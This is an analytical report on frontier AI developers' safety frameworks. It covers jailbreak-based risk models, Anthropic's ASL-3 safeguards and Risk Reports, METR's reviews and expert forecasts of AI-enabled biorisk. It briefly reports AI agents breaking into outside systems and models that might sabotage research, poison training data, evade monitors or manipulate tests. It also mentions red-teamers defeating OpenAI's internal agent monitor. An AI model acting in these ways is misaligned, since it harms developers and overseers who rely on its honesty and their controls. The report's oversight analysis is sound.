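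| When the novice gives up | Share of attempts | Success with no chatbot | Success with unguarded chatbot | Success with safeguarded chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| After 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| After 12 months | 10% | 1% | 4% | 1.5% |
| Expected deaths a year | | 130 | 760 | 180 |

The safeguards cut the chatbot's contribution from 630 expected deaths a year to 50.

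This result depends heavily on the shape of E(r). In the example, every further answer takes extra time. If novices could instead spend 50 hours finding a universal jailbreak and then reuse it, expected deaths would rise to about 680 a year, close to the 760 with no safeguards. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer retrain its filters every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has discovered, so that attackers must keep finding new ones. But the developer has to discover a jailbreak first, and someone planning an attack has good reason to keep theirs secret.

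The estimate of attackers' patience is just as important, and nobody has measured how long people who want to commit mass murder keep trying. If 20 per cent of novices would persist for a year, rather than 10 per cent, and correspondingly fewer would give up after a month, the uplift doubles to 100 deaths. The risk model has seven such inputs, and tests of the safeguards supply only E(r). Tests of the AI model's abilities inform two others, and the rest come from surveys of experts. Clymer and colleagues also cite "expert assessment" as evidence that the requests are representative and that the AI model has only one dangerous route.

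Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its six assumptions are false. One is that the number of attempts stays fixed, although more people might well try if a chatbot could help them. Their remedy is to choose values that overstate the risk, but they add that a developer that does this too often will raise false alarms.

Safeguards can also fail after release, so the developer keeps testing and allows itself one month to correct a problem. In a simulation with illustrative settings, a universal jailbreak took three months to push the risk above T, because novices needed that long to make use of it. A one-month response would be too slow for an attack that takes only days, and Clymer and colleagues do not resolve that problem.

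AISI, where three of the paper's authors work, regards the link between red-team results and risk as the paper's key contribution. The link is useful even when the inputs are poor. A developer that learns its filter takes 20 hours to bypass instead of 10 can at least calculate the effect on risk, and a critic can say which input is wrong.

### Anthropic's argument for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had to make such an argument for a real product in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than its earlier models had. Its policy required those safeguards to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains why the company believed they met this requirement.

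Anthropic does not use an equivalent of T. It writes that nobody can yet quantify this risk using solid real-world statistics. It therefore interprets its own standard as requiring it to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. It acknowledges that the standard could be read more strictly, as requiring safeguards to cover unlikely paths too or to work every time.

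Anthropic assumes that an attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, and therefore needs a universal jailbreak, most likely one that somebody else has published. Universal jailbreaks are hard to find. In a public challenge, only four people got all eight questions answered, after an average of 50 hours. Bounties and monitoring of online forums help Anthropic notice new jailbreaks, and it can often fix its classifiers within one to ten days. It concludes that a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak will be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

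Somebody could later check that figure against events, which is a strength, but Anthropic doesn't show how it derived the figure from the evidence. The figure allows for 36 to 73 unprotected days a year. If each jailbreak lasted five days, a new one would appear every 25 to 50 days. Such intermittent access would badly disrupt an attacker who needs help every day for months, but would hardly affect one who could get a good plan in a single afternoon and carry it out without the model. Anthropic says it cannot be confident about how likely this second kind of attack is, and provisionally leaves it out of the main analysis. It discusses six other variants, such as an attacker who steals the weights or buys a private jailbreak, and judges each unlikely, mostly by qualitative reasoning.

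Anthropic also had to apply evidence from one system to another. In the challenge, people attacked classifiers that blocked questions about chemical weapons. The released classifiers were smaller and set to refuse fewer legitimate requests. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains in a footnote that they also covered only biological weapons at first. To account for these differences, Anthropic disguised 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreak techniques, which gave about 10,000 test prompts, and the release version blocked 99.7 per cent of them. This is good evidence that it resists known techniques, but little evidence that it resists new ones.

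In one trial, 24 novices spent two or three days planning how to acquire a virus. Those with a working jailbreak did no better than those with only the internet, while those with an unguarded model did significantly better. If most jailbreaks damage a model's answers this much, the days when a model can be jailbroken matter less. But the trial had only eight people in each group and tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would have the same effect.

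Anthropic keeps some of the argument private. Its policy required a compelling case that it had mapped the threats sufficiently, but in the public version Anthropic says only that the details are internal. It has good reason to withhold them, because a detailed list of routes to a biological weapon would help attackers. However, outsiders therefore cannot check the assumption that an attacker needs weeks of help, on which most of the argument depends. Anthropic also withholds its documentation of how it meets the standard when its models run on partners' systems.

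There is less evidence on weight security. Anthropic says it is highly protected against most attackers, but this claim excludes states that specifically target the company. It mentions more than 100 new controls, including a rule that a second person must approve access to the weights. It also mentions audits and penetration tests but, like Google, gives no figures from them.

### Risk Reports and their outside reviewers

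Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic presents its arguments about all of its models together in a report that it expects to publish every three to six months. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), rates four risks in words. The company judges the risk from sabotage by its own models "very low but not negligible", and gives the same rating to the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. It calls the risk from automated research very low, and the risk from novel weapons low but substantially uncertain. It also concludes that its continued work passes a cost-benefit test for society, which is a much broader claim than that its safeguards are sufficient.

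Anthropic combines all the types of argument to support its rating for sabotage. It argues that Claude Opus 4.6 is not reliable enough at complex tasks to carry out a subtle plan, that alignment tests found no dangerous and consistent goals, and that monitoring and security would hinder the model if it had such goals. It then examines eight ways sabotage could happen, such as poisoning the training data of future models. This takes about 45 pages. The section on automated research takes five, and its central point is that the model is far from able to do all the necessary work by itself.

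METR has reviewed several of these arguments. Anthropic showed it a full draft for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and METR agreed with the company's assessment. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Opus 4.6, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. It was harsher about the five pages on automated research, writing in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it does not think the report adequately supports its conclusion. That verdict comes from an updated review that took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make, and METR had also seen nonpublic material. The risk may still be very low, since METR was judging whether Anthropic had shown that it is. But a reader who had only the public version, with its confident rating, could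 easily have missed the problem.

These reviews do not cover the argument about biological weapons. METR also distinguishes them from an assessment in which outsiders build their own case. A reviewer who starts with the developer's document tends to look for errors in it and may overlook a danger the developer never mentioned.

### What the regulator sees, and what comes before release

Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI have to justify to the regulator their judgment that a model's risks are acceptable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), based mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter, shows what this could involve for an imaginary developer. The developer defines tiers of risk, including at least one beyond the abilities of its current models, and describes the safeguards each tier requires. It assesses how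 well those safeguards work and adds a safety margin that depends on how uncertain it is. It goes ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

The public sees much less. In METR's example, the developer publishes summaries of its framework and model reports, and only "as necessary". A developer could therefore give the regulator an argument as detailed as the one by Clymer and colleagues but publish only a page of conclusions. Independent researchers would then have less to work with than Anthropic published voluntarily in 2025. The regulator may be well placed to ask for the missing details, but outsiders could not tell whether it had.

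Most of these duties concern models that a developer has finished or is about to release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its European and Californian obligations, applies its risk assessments to externally deployed models and, in some cases, to models used internally. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed also requiring a safety case before a frontier training run continues. One reason to require it this early is that AI agents have already broken into outside systems before being released.

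A safety case for a model still in training would be harder to write, because the developer can test the current model but has to forecast the one it will have in a month. Evidence about filters on a public chatbot would be irrelevant. The argument would depend mostly on weight security, how well the developer isolates the model, and monitoring, for which the evidence is weaker. The requirement could still help, because a developer that couldn't write a convincing case would have to stop training before the model became more capable.

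### Objections to safety cases

People who write a safety case usually want its conclusion to be true. A developer that has spent heavily on a model will find it easy to notice evidence that the model is safe, and to stop looking once it has enough. Clymer and colleagues try to limit this bias. Their testers own no shares in the company, earn a bonus for getting past the safeguards, and lose their place if they do much worse than their colleagues. The team that builds the safeguards doesn't see the test questions. These rules should make the measurement of E(r) less biased, but they don't apply to the estimates of attackers' patience, which the developer could skew by choosing optimistic experts.

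A better protection is to state in advance what would show the argument to be wrong. Anthropic's 2025 policy required this, and its estimate of one day in five to ten nearly meets the requirement. In its safeguards report, the company also lists changes that would make it reconsider, such as signs that attackers pay more for a universal jailbreak than its bounty does, and promises an investigation and corrective action within 30 days. However, it sets no numerical trigger for most of these changes and calls its possible responses examples rather than commitments.

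Critics also worry about false precision. A figure of 50 expected deaths a year looks like a measurement, although it doubles when one guess about patience changes. Clymer and colleagues reply that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, and that readers should treat the result with caution. Anthropic avoids the problem by rating risks in words, but these ratings are vague. It described the sabotage risk as "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in 2025, and used the same words for the more capable Opus 4.6 in 2026. Readers can't tell from this whether the risk stayed the same or grew tenfold. A wide range, with the reasons for its width, would reflect the uncertainty better than a single figure and be more informative than the phrase.

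The most serious objection is that developers judge their own work. Anthropic wrote the standard for Opus 4, interpreted it, and then decided that Opus 4 had met it. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has a section on external review, which covers how to choose reviewers and what access they get. METR's negative verdict on automated research is evidence that such reviews are more than a formality. But reviewers still depend on the developer for access, and some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no such veto, though METR cautions that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

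Outsiders can also test a safeguard by attacking it. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. A reviewer who had only read OpenAI's description of the system would have had little chance of finding them.

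## Why most developers state safeguards without arguing that they work

A developer can name a safeguard without giving any reason to think it is strong enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, does this in the row of its main table on models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, special access for trusted users, red-teaming, bug bounties and "a number of noteworthy security controls", but doesn't explain why these would be enough. In the next column, it recommends that every frontier developer "make a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but doesn't guarantee it,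 and the policy doesn't contain the argument.

The changelog does give a reason for one narrower decision. In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It explained that the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. A critic could reply that one employee who stole the weights might publish them, giving everyone an unguarded copy. Anthropic may have a good answer, but critics can raise this objection only because Anthropic explained the change.

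The twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored on 65 criteria in 2025 differ in the same way. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Google DeepMind recommended much stronger security, explaining that someone with unrestricted access to a sufficiently capable model could use it to develop even more powerful ones. This explains why security matters, but it isn't evidence that the recommended level would prevent theft. Stelling and colleagues found no developer that had proved its safeguards sufficient to meet its own thresholds.

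Most frameworks therefore don't prove that their safeguards are sufficient, and often they give no reason to think so. An explanation for the lack of proof may not explain why they give no reasons.

### Immature science and undefined targets

Developers mostly cite the state of the science as their reason for not arguing that their safeguards work. The Frontier Model Forum calls safeguards for frontier models "nascent" and reports that only some developers have begun to document how their test results support their safety claims. Meta hoped that publishing its framework would encourage research on quantifying risks. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests and safeguards future models will need.

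Holden Karnofsky gives the fullest account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He led the work on Anthropic's new policy, but the views in the piece are his own. He thinks a list of required safeguards makes sense only where developers understand a risk fairly well. He considers this at least moderately true of ASL-3 and much less true of more dangerous models. Even at ASL-3, the evidence is unclear. More than nine months after activating those safeguards as a precaution, and after a randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

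If one company can give a reason for a measure, the immaturity of the science does not explain why another gives none. Anthropic published block rates and an estimate of how often its filters would fail, and Amazon described mathematical proofs about some of its security software. xAI set out five steps by which someone could use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, and Stelling and colleagues found no other developer that had published such a risk model. Yet they gave xAI the lowest mark of the twelve for its account of safeguards. Since xAI could describe the steps of an attack, it could presumably also explain how its security standards would help prevent one.

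Stelling and colleagues calculated how a company would score if it matched the best result any company achieved on each of their 65 criteria. It would score 75 per cent for governance, compared with a median of 20, but only 28 per cent for risk analysis and evaluation, compared with a median of 17. They suggest that good governance methods already exist but most companies haven't adopted them, whereas good methods of risk analysis may not exist yet. If they are right, the state of the science can explain why nobody has shown that safeguards keep risk below a given level, but not why a company doesn't say who checks them.

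This kind of comparison has limits. Amazon's proofs work because engineers can specify exactly what encryption software should do, but nobody can specify every harmful question a chatbot should refuse. Some promises are also easier for some companies to make than for others. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score came from a company outside the five leading developers, and Stelling and colleagues note that such companies may face less pressure to carry out what they write.

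Comparing companies can't explain a gap that they all share. None of the twelve set a numerical standard for its misuse safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 per cent. Such a standard may be impossible, or all twelve may have had the same motive for avoiding one. Anthropic measured a 99.7 per cent block rate against known jailbreaks, so a developer could write a number of this kind into its framework, but nobody can yet show that it corresponds to an acceptable level of risk.

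To do that, the developer would also need to say what level of risk is acceptable. None of the twelve gave a risk tolerance that combined a severity with a probability. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm would make it stop. A developer can choose a tolerance without any new science, so the missing tolerances still need an explanation.

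Anthropic has moved further from a fixed limit on risk. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic now argues that no company can promise this alone, because the total risk depends on what other developers do. It instead commits to describing the remaining risk and explaining whether the benefits justify it. Critics can still dispute that reasoning, but they can no longer cite a level of risk that Anthropic promised not to exceed.

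### The charge of unwarranted confidence

Some critics think that uncertainty is a reason to give more numbers. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that a developer should quantify its uncertainty, even if it has to start with a guess and revise it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, published the essay, but they do not speak for it. They found that none of the five frameworks they reviewed, dated between December 2023 and March 2025, provided for estimating probabilities. NASA, by contrast, often publishes both its estimated chance of a catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop.

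Part of Collman and colleagues' case concerns wording. Google, for instance, described safeguards for "models that pose risks of severe harm through misuse". They would have it write "models that we assess to pose" such risks, because a test can miss a dangerous ability. Without the added words, the framework reads as though every dangerous model will get the safeguards, when only the models that Google recognises as dangerous will.

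They also object that developers list the risks they can foresee instead of estimating the total risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer identifies five routes to catastrophe and reduces the risk from each to 0.02 per cent a year, or about 0.1 per cent combined. If routes that nobody has thought of add another 0.5 per cent, the true total is six times as high as the combined figure, and nothing in the framework shows this.

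The best example from Collman and colleagues is Anthropic's March 2025 policy. Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive AI models could be dangerous but left them out of its commitments because it did not understand the risk well enough. Elsewhere in the policy, it promised to make a compelling case that no threat it had left out carried substantial risk. Collman and colleagues point out that poor understanding of a risk is no evidence that it is small.

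This criticism is fair for the documents they read, but at least four of the five have since changed. Anthropic now warns that models may learn to detect and manipulate its tests, and it must analyse the risk that remains after safeguards. It still describes that risk in words, so the request for numbers still applies. A developer could pick a conveniently small number, but Collman and colleagues welcome the arguments that would follow, since outsiders can't dispute an estimate they haven't seen.

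They also write that protections against jailbreaks tend to fail within minutes or days and that there is no principled reason to expect this to change. This argument is weaker, because AISI's testers have since needed hours instead of minutes to get past the best biological safeguards, although they still succeeded every time.

Collman and colleagues suspect that developers avoid giving numerical estimates because honest ones would look unacceptable to investors and policymakers. Karnofsky's account from inside Anthropic provides some support. Under the company's old policy, a model that crossed one of the highest thresholds could have forced it to pause. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were below those thresholds or that safeguards were on track to be strong enough, though he doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

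Karnofsky blames the pressure against reporting high risk on the policy's consequences, whereas Collman and colleagues blame commercial incentives that any policy would leave in place. Future reports may help decide between these explanations. If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic should find it easier to report a high risk now that doing so no longer triggers a pause. If Collman and colleagues are right, its ratings will stay low even as the evidence gets worse. Anthropic's first report under the new policy found no high risk, which fits both explanations because the risk may really have been low.

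### Secrets and lawsuits

A detailed argument that safeguards work could help an attacker. The Forum warns that developers who share their threat models have to avoid "creating roadmaps for malicious actors". Anthropic allows itself to redact its reports to protect public safety, trade secrets, privacy, and information that the law or a contract forbids it to disclose.

The need for secrecy is a good reason to leave out particular details. But Amazon published nearly three pages on its security measures, including the encryption standards it uses, and evidently thought this was safe. A developer can also publish how long testers took to break a filter without publishing how they did it. If even that is too sensitive, it can say that an argument exists and show it to an outside reviewer. Anthropic's current policy requires the company to disclose each redaction and aim to justify it briefly.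 Secrecy therefore explains gaps in an argument much better than it explains the lack of one, unless the developer also wants to hide the fact that it is withholding something.

Fear of legal liability is another plausible reason, since California can fine a developer for breaching its own framework. A promise of "appropriate" security is harder to break than a promise of a particular block rate. In August 2025, while California's bill was pending, xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework, which is consistent with a concern about liability.

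However, the practice began before the law. Collman and colleagues found no process for estimating residual risk in OpenAI's December 2023 framework, which came out more than a year before the California bill. Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate documents because, it says, it wants to keep its policy focused on its most important measures. It may also hope to keep regulators from treating the policy as a list of enforceable promises, but that is a guess. The law can also encourage developers to argue that their safeguards work, as the European code does by requiring them to justify their judgment that a risk is acceptable.

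### Freedom to change course

There is much better evidence that developers want to be able to change their minds. Anthropic calls lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid". In its September 2025 framework, Google made updates to its safety cases optional, after promising them in the previous version. Stelling and colleagues also quote phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" from many frameworks, often in passages about decisions as important as pausing development.

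Karnofsky argues that inflexible promises can make safety worse. The more uncertain a developer is about the future, the more likely it is to commit to the wrong thing, and staff who think a requirement is unreasonable may satisfy its wording while ignoring its purpose. He worries that this happened to some extent with ASL-3 security. Anthropic put a lot of effort into limiting how fast data could leave its systems, which he considers a reasonable bet, but he thinks the focus on protecting model weights may have led the company to neglect more ordinary security improvements that would have helped against many threats.

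This is a serious argument against promising a particular safeguard years in advance, but a much weaker one against explaining why today's safeguard works, because the developer can revise the explanation whenever it changes the safeguard. Karnofsky's experience suggests as much. After Anthropic published its 2025 report on the ASL-3 safeguards, staff considering a change often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update. He liked this because it discouraged changes that increased risk but still allowed them.

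Anthropic's new policy gives the company more freedom but also requires it to publish more of its reasoning, which suggests that wanting flexibility isn't enough to stop a developer from explaining itself. The desire for flexibility is a good explanation for why developers avoid making promises, but it explains why they don't give reasons only where they fear that outsiders will treat an explanation as a promise.

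### Other documents and demanding readers

Stelling and colleagues assessed only the frameworks, so they would not have given credit for an argument that a developer published elsewhere. This matters a great deal for Anthropic because its policy leaves most of the argument to its Risk Reports, which must discuss how effective the safeguards are. OpenAI also publishes safeguard tests in its models' system cards. Someone who read only the frameworks would underestimate how much reasoning these two companies have published.

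These documents don't fully replace an argument in the framework, because developers publish them once a model exists. A report on the present model won't tell an outsider whether the safeguards planned for the next, more dangerous one would be enough. Karnofsky also distinguishes a Risk Report from a safety case. A safety case is meant to show that a system meets a standard, while a Risk Report is supposed to describe the risk, whatever it is. He expects this to make honesty easier, but it also means that a company can publish a thorough report without claiming that its safeguards are sufficient.

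Perhaps more developers would argue that their safeguards work if someone with power over them insisted on it. Anthropic wrote its 2025 safeguards report to explain to its board, as well as to the public, why it believed it had met its own standard. Few developers seem to answer to anyone who would demand such an explanation. Only three of the twelve frameworks gave the board more than a minimal role in overseeing risk, and none included a promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

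Giving someone the power to decide doesn't guarantee that a developer will publish an argument that its safeguards work. Naver, a South Korean technology company, gives its board or a risk committee the final decision, yet it scored only 8 per cent for its account of safeguards. Its board may receive such an argument privately, or it may never have asked for one.

Anthropic commits to a full outside review when a report covers models that can automate AI research and omits information an outsider would need to assess the risk. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which provides some oversight from outside the board, can also request a review of any report, though that review may be private. Karnofsky says the company wants such reviews sooner but has little experience with them and struggles to find qualified, independent reviewers. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research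 centre GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports but points out that they still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Learning or accountability

Stelling and colleagues suggest that today's frameworks are better at helping a company learn than at helping outsiders hold it to account. Vague wording and delayed decisions may suit a company that is still learning how to manage a new risk, but they are a problem for a regulator who needs to know what the company will do and whether that is enough. Stelling and colleagues don't say which purpose frameworks ought to serve, but lawmakers increasingly assume it is accountability. Anthropic (2026) also claimed this purpose when it announced version 3.0 of its framework, saying it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

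Karnofsky's account fits the first purpose. He writes that most of a framework's effect depends on people in the company taking it seriously, and that nobody knows enough to write a framework that would improve a company where no one takes it seriously. Staff who take it seriously can ask a colleague why a safeguard should work, whereas outsiders have only the text.

But a company that wants to learn also needs to write down its reasons. According to Karnofsky, some people believed that ASL-3 security was meant to stop even skilled Anthropic employees with authorised access to the weights, while others believed it was meant to do less. A paragraph explaining the standard's purpose might have cleared this up. He also found that by writing the 2025 safeguards report, the company learned where its defences were weakest and which parts of its argument mattered most. A company focused on learning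 may be justified in making few firm promises, but its framework should still give reasons unless the company keeps them in private documents.

The immature science and the lack of stated tolerances are good explanations for why no developer has proved its safeguards sufficient. They don't explain why some developers give no reasons at all, since others have given some. The best-supported explanation for giving none is that developers value their discretion and few people can make them explain themselves. Much of the evidence comes from one company and from an insider defending a policy he helped write, so this explanation may not hold for xAI or Naver. Secrecy accounts for some missing details, and Anthropic, at least, argues mainly in other documents. The claims that developers keep quiet to avoid fines, or because they know the true risk would look unacceptable, remain conjecture.

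The European regulator is well placed to find out more, because it can ask developers for arguments that the public never sees. If they send detailed reasoning that they leave out of their public frameworks, the main obstacle was probably secrecy or a lack of demand. If they send little more than lists of safeguards, they probably have no such reasoning.

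## What experts judge the safeguards would achieve

When a developer doesn't explain why its safeguards are strong enough, outsiders can ask experts how much difference they expect the safeguards to make. Several research groups have done this since 2024. Most of the experts expect safeguards to help, and some expect them to help a great deal. But the questions usually combined a developer's safeguards with government action, so the answers are weaker evidence about frameworks than they appear.

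### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The most specific estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). Its researchers surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, 27 of whom had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work. They also surveyed 22 superforecasters, generalists with a strong record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated how that chance would change if language models reached various abilities, and if companies and governments took certain measures.

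The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Some other abilities raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

The researchers also asked experts about a more direct danger, in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25 per cent, or 0.4 per cent if companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. In a milder version, where AI had enabled a tenth of non-experts to make the virus, the same measures also brought the estimated risk close to the baseline.

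### Model safeguards and DNA screening

No AI developer's framework controls DNA screening, which in this scenario major economies would impose on the companies that make DNA to order. The AI measures also went beyond what one developer can promise. The experts had to imagine that frontier models must stay proprietary, so that nobody could download an unguarded one, but a developer can't make its competitors keep their weights private.

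Together, the two measures would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added to the baseline. This combined figure is compatible with very different views of how much each measure contributes. If each measure alone would leave some fraction of the added risk, and the two work independently, those fractions must multiply to about 0.105 (0.1 divided by 0.95). In the table, only the 0.40 per cent comes from the experts, and the rest is hypothetical.

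| Assumption | Risk with model safeguards only | Risk with DNA screening only | Risk with both | Points that safeguards remove if screening already exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening is stronger | 0.80% | 0.49% | 0.40% | 0.09 |
| Both are equally strong | 0.61% | 0.61% | 0.40% | 0.21 |
| Safeguards are stronger | 0.49% | 0.80% | 0.40% | 0.40 |

If safeguards and screening are equally strong, a developer's safeguards alone would lower the risk by 0.64 percentage points. Where governments already require screening, they would lower it by only 0.21 points, because screening would have stopped many of the same people.

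Screening might also stop people who never used AI, which would lower the risk from other sources. The final 0.4 per cent could then be, for example, 0.2 per cent from other sources and 0.2 per cent from AI. So the total risk could return to near the old baseline while AI still accounted for much of it. Even an extra 0.1 percentage points would mean more than 100 expected deaths a year, and whether that is acceptable depends on the risk tolerance.

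Screening does have an advantage over a second filter on the same chatbot. The would-be weapon maker has to get his material somewhere, whichever chatbot advised him, so screening can catch someone who has switched to a less guarded model. (He could still look for a supplier in a country without such a law.)

The forecast also depends on how well the experts expected the jailbreak protections to work. If they assumed filters that nobody could bypass, 0.4 per cent is too optimistic, because AISI's tests showed that skilled people can usually bypass the real ones.

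### What 272 experts expect by 2030

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a larger panel a much broader question in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 participants from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

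Experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. They did this once for a world in which organisations and governments continue their existing practices, and once for a world with "pragmatic mitigations".

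With these mitigations, the experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophe from AI systems with dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 per cent to 12 per cent. The estimate fell from 21 per cent to 12 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, and by about 8 percentage points to 9 per cent for misaligned AI.

These reductions are not estimates of what safety frameworks achieve, because Saeri and colleagues told the experts only that organisations and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address AI's risks. One expert may have pictured better classifiers and another an international treaty. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different policies in mind, but they kept the description short because they feared that details, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor people on numbers whose practical meaning was unclear.

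The scenario without the mitigations also includes existing frameworks, since companies would continue their current practices. The panel therefore expected a 21.5 per cent risk with those frameworks in place, and the fall to 12 per cent would come from doing more than companies do now. An expert who believed that current frameworks prevent half of all AI catastrophes could have given the same answers as one who believed they prevent none, so the estimates do not measure how much the panel thought those frameworks reduce risk.

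The experts may also have been expressing a general belief that effort helps. Their average severity ratings fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale for all 24 risks in the study, even though the risks ranged from toxic content to weapons. Their estimates of the probability of catastrophe fell most for some of the worst risks. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, that mitigations may already be under way, or that higher estimates had more room to fall. They can't distinguish between these explanations, and they didn't ask the experts which measures would work.

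Saeri and colleagues note that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk-governance frameworks. The panel put the risk with the mitigations in place at 12 per cent, which is lower than without them but still unacceptable by that standard.

### Which measures experts favour

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 specific measures would effectively reduce four risks: weapons of mass destruction, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, and harmful discrimination. The table gives the lowest and highest agreement across the four risks for some of the most popular measures.

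| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audits of a model before release | 62–87% |
| Outside assessment of how a developer tests its models | 63–83% |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | 51–84% |
| Thresholds that halt development or deployment | 51–78% |

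Most frameworks depend on risk assessments, thresholds and filters, so it is encouraging that a majority of experts supported all of them for every risk. However, the thresholds in the survey were stricter than those in most frameworks, because a third party would set them and crossing one would trigger an immediate halt. The survey also assumed that the law requires each measure, that developers carry it out well, and that competent regulators oversee it. Even if a developer did everything its voluntary framework promised, the framework would satisfy only the assumption that measures are carried out well.

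The percentages show how many experts agreed that a measure is effective, not how much risk they thought it would remove. If 84 per cent agree that filters are effective, they could all think filters remove a fifth of the risk, or all think they remove nine-tenths. A measure with wide support could therefore prevent less harm than one that divides the experts.

The high agreement is less surprising given how Uuk and colleagues chose the measures. Their criteria included whether experts had already recommended a measure for similar risks, and they took some measures from documents by Anthropic and OpenAI. Only 7.9 per cent of respondents worked in industry. The survey took place in 2024, before most developers had published a framework, and respondents could not take account of the later jailbreak tests.

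### The scientific review's verdict

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rather than collecting numerical estimates from a panel, and concluded that the effectiveness of frameworks is uncertain. They think frameworks can be useful under specific conditions, for risks with a credible pathway to harm. They also describe frameworks as the most detailed form of voluntary AI risk management that organisations currently use.

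Bengio and colleagues are uncertain partly because companies may not keep their promises. Perfect compliance would remove that uncertainty, but they also report limited evidence on how well safeguards work across the many ways people use AI, and say that developers differ widely in how much they disclose. They think it is too early to assess how the new laws in Europe, South Korea and California will affect actual risk.

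This verdict is not independent of the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. At least six people who worked on the review, including two chapter leads, also co-authored the study, and many of the study's co-authors served on its panel. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field and is no reason to dismiss either source, but agreement between the two should count for less than agreement between two separate groups.

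### A check against a laboratory trial

Researchers can rarely compare forecasts of this kind with what happened. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, does so for a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which language models gave novices no detectable advantage on the core tasks. Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three of those tasks.

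| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, models and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters came closest, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. Parry and colleagues also scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial, and the 15 best forecasters were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Perhaps people who have done laboratory work for years forget how hard it is for a beginner.

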